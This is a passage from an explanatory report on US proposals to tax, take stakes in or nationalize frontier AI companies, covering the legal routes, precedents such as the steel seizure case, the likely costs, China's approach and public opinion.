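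A seven-member commission would manage the shares, with no more than four members from one party. The president would choose them from names that Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them. According to its summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would reserve seats for experts in AI safety and in managing large funds, and for people who represent labour, privacy and public safety. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needs a majority but could not force one through alone. The companies would keep the model weights. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president might be able to dismiss commissioners who voted against his wishes.

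Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. The estimate implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion, more than four times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the fund would therefore come from other companies in data centres, computing infrastructure and robotics, which the tax also covers.

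Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill in June as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### What the new Congress may do

The Democrats who won both chambers in November will find it easier to investigate AI companies than to acquire them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will begin in early 2027. Leading House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours. Senator Maria Cantwell, who will probably lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Others have suggested federal charters for AI companies, like those that banks hold. A charter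 could give the government lasting control over what a company releases while letting the company keep its models.

Trump can veto any of this, and WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* reports that he has threatened to veto the Democrats' agenda. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will have 56 of 100 senators and at least 250 of 435 House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Democrats could try to pass Sanders's tax through the special budget procedure, which needs only a simple Senate majority, but Trump could veto that too.

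Wiblin thinks Congress can still make progress by adding measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. That might work for testing or better security, but it is much less likely to work for a takeover of companies worth trillions of dollars.

The table shows what each step would change, or did change while it lasted.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Title to the weights | Custody | Control |
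|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Lifted after about three weeks | Company | Company and its cloud providers | Government could forbid use |
| September accord | Signed, but voluntary | Company | Company and its cloud providers | Company |
| 5 per cent shareholdings | Under discussion | Company | Company and its cloud providers | Company, unless the shares carry special rights |
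| S. 2938 | Not passed | Company | Company, with a copy for the Energy Department if it asks | Government could block release until the developer complied |
| Sanders bill | Not passed | Company, half owned by a public fund | Company and its cloud providers | Shared between a public commission and the other shareholders |

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further: a model that passes a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude showed that military dependence has already begun.

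### How China steers its developers

The Chinese government has more power over private companies than the American government does, so it has less need to seize them. Since 2023 developers have had to register public chatbots and submit them to security assessments. The Cairo Review describes other means of control, including cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, partnerships with state-owned companies and informal instructions through party channels. The state is also building large computing centres and can decide who uses them, which gives it strong influence over developers who are short of chips.

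The Chinese government sometimes buys a small stake in a company to gain influence over it. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. The stake was a fifth of the size of the one Altman offered, but it came with more insight into the company's decisions.

The Cairo Review gives a practical reason for this restraint. Chinese developers compete for the best engineers, change their products quickly and need paying customers. A nationalized laboratory could lose its best staff and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers. China still promises in law to support private business, and a 2025 act reaffirmed the private sector's place in the economy.

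Beijing might take harder measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if a war over Taiwan seemed near. It might also act if the United States passed a dangerous capability threshold first, or if Chinese developers moved too much of their computing abroad. Even then, according to the Cairo Review, tighter licensing and compulsory access would probably come before a formal seizure.

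China has also let Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of powerful models, which anyone can then copy. The government has a great deal of influence over the developers but no exclusive custody of those models. This arrangement suits a country that wants its AI widely used, and it is close to the opposite of the full proposal.

### Models that public bodies own

Several governments have paid for models of their own, but none is at the frontier. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations in this case. That is a sixteenth of the threshold in S. 2938, so Apertus would not qualify as an advanced system under the bill.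 The developers published the weights, the code and details of the training data so that researchers and businesses could build on them.

A government research institute in Abu Dhabi has published a series of models called Falcon since 2023. State-owned China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a model with a trillion weights on Chinese chips. These projects show that public bodies can train large models, but not that they can keep up with the leading developers.

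A government could have a frontier model in secret, but it would need a very large data centre and many specialists whom companies also want. What is known about American intelligence suggests that it has no such model. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which it would have had little reason to do if it had a better model of its own.

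### Legal routes in the United States

The simplest way for a government to take over a company is to buy it, which in the United States requires the owners' agreement and money from Congress. The administration paid for its Intel shares mainly with grants that Congress had already approved for chipmaking, but no comparable fund exists for buying a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Buying shares on the market might not be enough to control OpenAI, because a non-profit foundation has appointed its directors since its 2025 restructuring. A buyer would probably need the foundation's consent.

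If the owners refuse to sell, the government can use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which courts normally set at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and weights that a company keeps secret would probably qualify. But officials may take only what Congress has authorized, and the general federal law on eminent domain covers real estate. It might allow the government to take a data centre's site, but taking the weights would probably need a new law.

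Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 for confiscation. The act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders, direct scarce materials and services to defence work, and collect information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. No court has decided whether an order under it could force a company to remove a model's restrictions or retrain it.

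The act is a poor tool for taking ownership. The original version let the president requisition property, with compensation, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. The act's rules on compulsory orders also exclude employment contracts, so officials could order a service from Anthropic but not order its researchers to work for the government.

Secrecy laws cover even less. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to publish a patent application if publication would endanger national security, but a developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Officials can normally classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it, which excludes the weights of a purely commercial model. The main exception is the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons information. Congress could extend that rule to AI models, which would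 stop a company from sharing its weights but would not transfer them to the government.

### The steel seizure case

The president might be tempted to act without Congress in an emergency. President Truman did so on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, when a strike threatened to stop steel production. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies kept title, and their managers continued to run the mills for the government.

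The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from a law or the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories during strikes and had decided against it. Truman could have tried to requisition the mills under the Defense Production Act, which then allowed it, but his lawyers said that procedure was too slow.

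Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later courts. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes. A seizure of OpenAI by presidential order would be legally weak under this test, because Congress let the general requisition power lapse. The government's lawyers could answer that Congress has never considered an emergency like superintelligence, but the Court rejected a similar appeal to emergency when American troops were at war.

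One surviving law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, might help the president take over an AI system. A section of it lets him place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. If a plant's owner refuses, the president can take possession of the plant and pay fair compensation. Congress was thinking of factories and mines, so a court would have to decide whether an AI model counts as goods and a data centre as a plant.

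The steel case also shows how slowly a court can act. Truman held the mills for eight weeks before giving them back, which would be long enough for officials to copy an AI company's weights many times. A court could order the officials to return the servers and delete the weights, but it could not easily check that they had kept no copy.

### A new law

Congress could remove most of these obstacles by passing a law, as it did for atomic energy in 1946. The government has also taken over an industry without becoming its owner. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, under powers that Congress had granted the year before. In 1918 Congress promised the owners payments based on their average earnings over three earlier years. The government returned the railways in 1920.

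Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, prefers the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) as a model. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for government factories and a dam at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River. Congress rejected his offer and later created the TVA, a public corporation, to produce the electricity. The TVA could set salaries outside the civil service scale, which would be useful to a state AI developer. Kim also mentions "golden shares", which would give the government control at very little cost by letting it veto a company's decisions when public safety was in danger.

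| Route | What it could give the state | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Title and custody | Willing sellers and money from Congress |
| Eminent domain | Title and custody | Authority from Congress and full compensation |
| Defense Production Act | Priority service and information | No power to take ownership or to conscript staff |
| Secrecy orders | Some control over publication | Little reach over private commercial models |
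| Seizure by presidential order | Temporary custody | The steel seizure case |
| New statute | Title, custody and control | A possible veto, and full compensation for what the state takes |

No route to a takeover would let the government force a company's employees to work for it, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. A new law could forbid private companies to train frontier models, but their researchers could still refuse to work for the state.

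### What it would cost

OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth roughly $3 trillion. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Gulf News puts Anthropic's value, including employees' shares and options, at about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading on 19 November.

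These values change quickly. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefly reached about $2 trillion that day. At the next morning's price of $88, it was worth roughly $1.6 trillion. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion before investors became more cautious. A buyer also usually pays more than the market price for a whole listed company. At a 30 per cent premium, the two companies would cost $3.9 trillion.

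Even at $3 trillion, buying two American companies would cost more than 40 per cent of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. If it borrowed the money at 4.5 per cent, the interest would be $135 billion a year. Dolan cites the historian Nicholas Mulder's estimate that governments around the world have taken half a trillion dollars in assets since 2020, which is one sixth of the $3 trillion.

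A state that bought the companies would also take on their contracts. Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing with partners including Amazon and Google. The state could use some of this computing to train new models, but it would need much less to answer requests if it served far fewer people.

Investors value AI companies for what they expect them to earn from customers. A government that bought the companies and kept the system to itself would pay for those earnings and then give up most of them. It might try to lower the price by banning private frontier models before making an offer. But courts generally disregard a loss of value caused by the government's own plan to take the property, so the owners would have a good argument for the price before the ban.

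Buying two companies would not make the state the only owner of a frontier model either, because SpaceX owns Grok and Google has its own AI business. SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, and Google's AI business has no separate share price. To buy these AI businesses, the state would have to split up the companies or pay for parts it did not want, such as SpaceX's rockets.

A government taking over OpenAI might also have to buy out a foreign government. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) lists MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, among the investors in OpenAI's latest round. Such a stake gives Abu Dhabi a claim to compensation, but not access to the weights.

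### Buying only the weights

A government could pay much less for a single model than for a whole company. If it bought exclusive rights to Anthropic's best model, and the company lost all its sales for six months while it trained a replacement, Anthropic would lose $34 billion in revenue at the third quarter's rate. That is about 2 per cent of the company's value on its first day of trading. A copy should cost far less still if Anthropic could keep selling the model.

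Unless the contract covered the code, the training data and the records of failed experiments as well as the model, officials could run the model but would struggle to improve it. They would also need their own chips, because Anthropic rents most of its computing from other companies. The staff could start on the next model, which might soon make the state's purchase out of date.

Buying the whole company would not fully solve this, because employees can leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was reinstated within five days. A government that owned all of OpenAI could face the same threat, especially if it cut salaries.

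### Objections and public opinion

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, rejected Sanders's plan in June. He said he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax", because AI executives had frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment. But he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. Ma quotes his prediction that AI in government hands would "curate reality", watch Americans on a massive scale and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. He compared the result to a Chinese-style social credit system, and thought conservatives should fear it more than a central bank digital currency.

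Sacks's warning applies best to a state that runs the AI its citizens depend on. It applies much less to a government with a non-voting 5 per cent stake. A secret military system would not rewrite anyone's news, although it could still be used for surveillance.

Sacks conceded that Sanders's proposal resonates with the public, including some conservatives. But polls on AI mostly concern regulation, so they are poor evidence of what people think about ownership. Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development, and that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly. People who agree with both statements might want a state takeover, or might trust the government even less than the companies. A useful poll would ask about ownership separately, because someone could welcome a yearly payment from AI profits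 and still object to the government owning the only powerful model.

Public opinion could also change suddenly after a serious accident. Wiblin expects that the public might then want to punish AI companies and that better-informed campaigners would unite behind a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of state ownership would have to persuade an angry public that the government should keep building what it had just forbidden companies to build.
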